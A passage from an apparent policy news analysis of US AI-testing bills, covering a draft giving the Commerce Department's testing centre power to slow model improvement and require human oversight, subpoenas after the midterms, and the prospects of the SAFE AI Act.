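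The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Hashim still calls CAISI, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim reads this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. It conflicts directly with the goal of dominance, because a federal office could order an American company to slow down while its Chinese competitors carried on. The bill's supporters would need to give the centre far more money and staff than it has now, and to explain how they would deal with those competitors.

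### What the midterms changed

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November and will take control of Congress in January. They will then choose which bills get hearings and votes, and their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the August framework and the unpublished evaluations by the Commerce Department's testing centre. The committees could read these in private if publication would be dangerous. Subpoenas are probably the quickest way the elections could affect the secret checks, because they do not need the president's agreement.

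A law requiring tests would need the president's signature, unless two thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors of testing bills will have to introduce them again.

Democrats will therefore need Republican support. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Obernolte helped lead the original FRONTIER Act but is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Other Republicans have shown interest in some kind of safeguard. Representative Nathaniel Moran has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with protections that still let the country move fast. Supporters could also attach a testing requirement to the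 annual defence bill, which a president is less likely to veto. Congress is trying to do the same with chip controls.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, the voluntary system would stay in place for some time. If the bill passed in April 2027 and Trump signed it, the commerce secretary would almost immediately be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not begin until October 2028, a month before the next presidential election.
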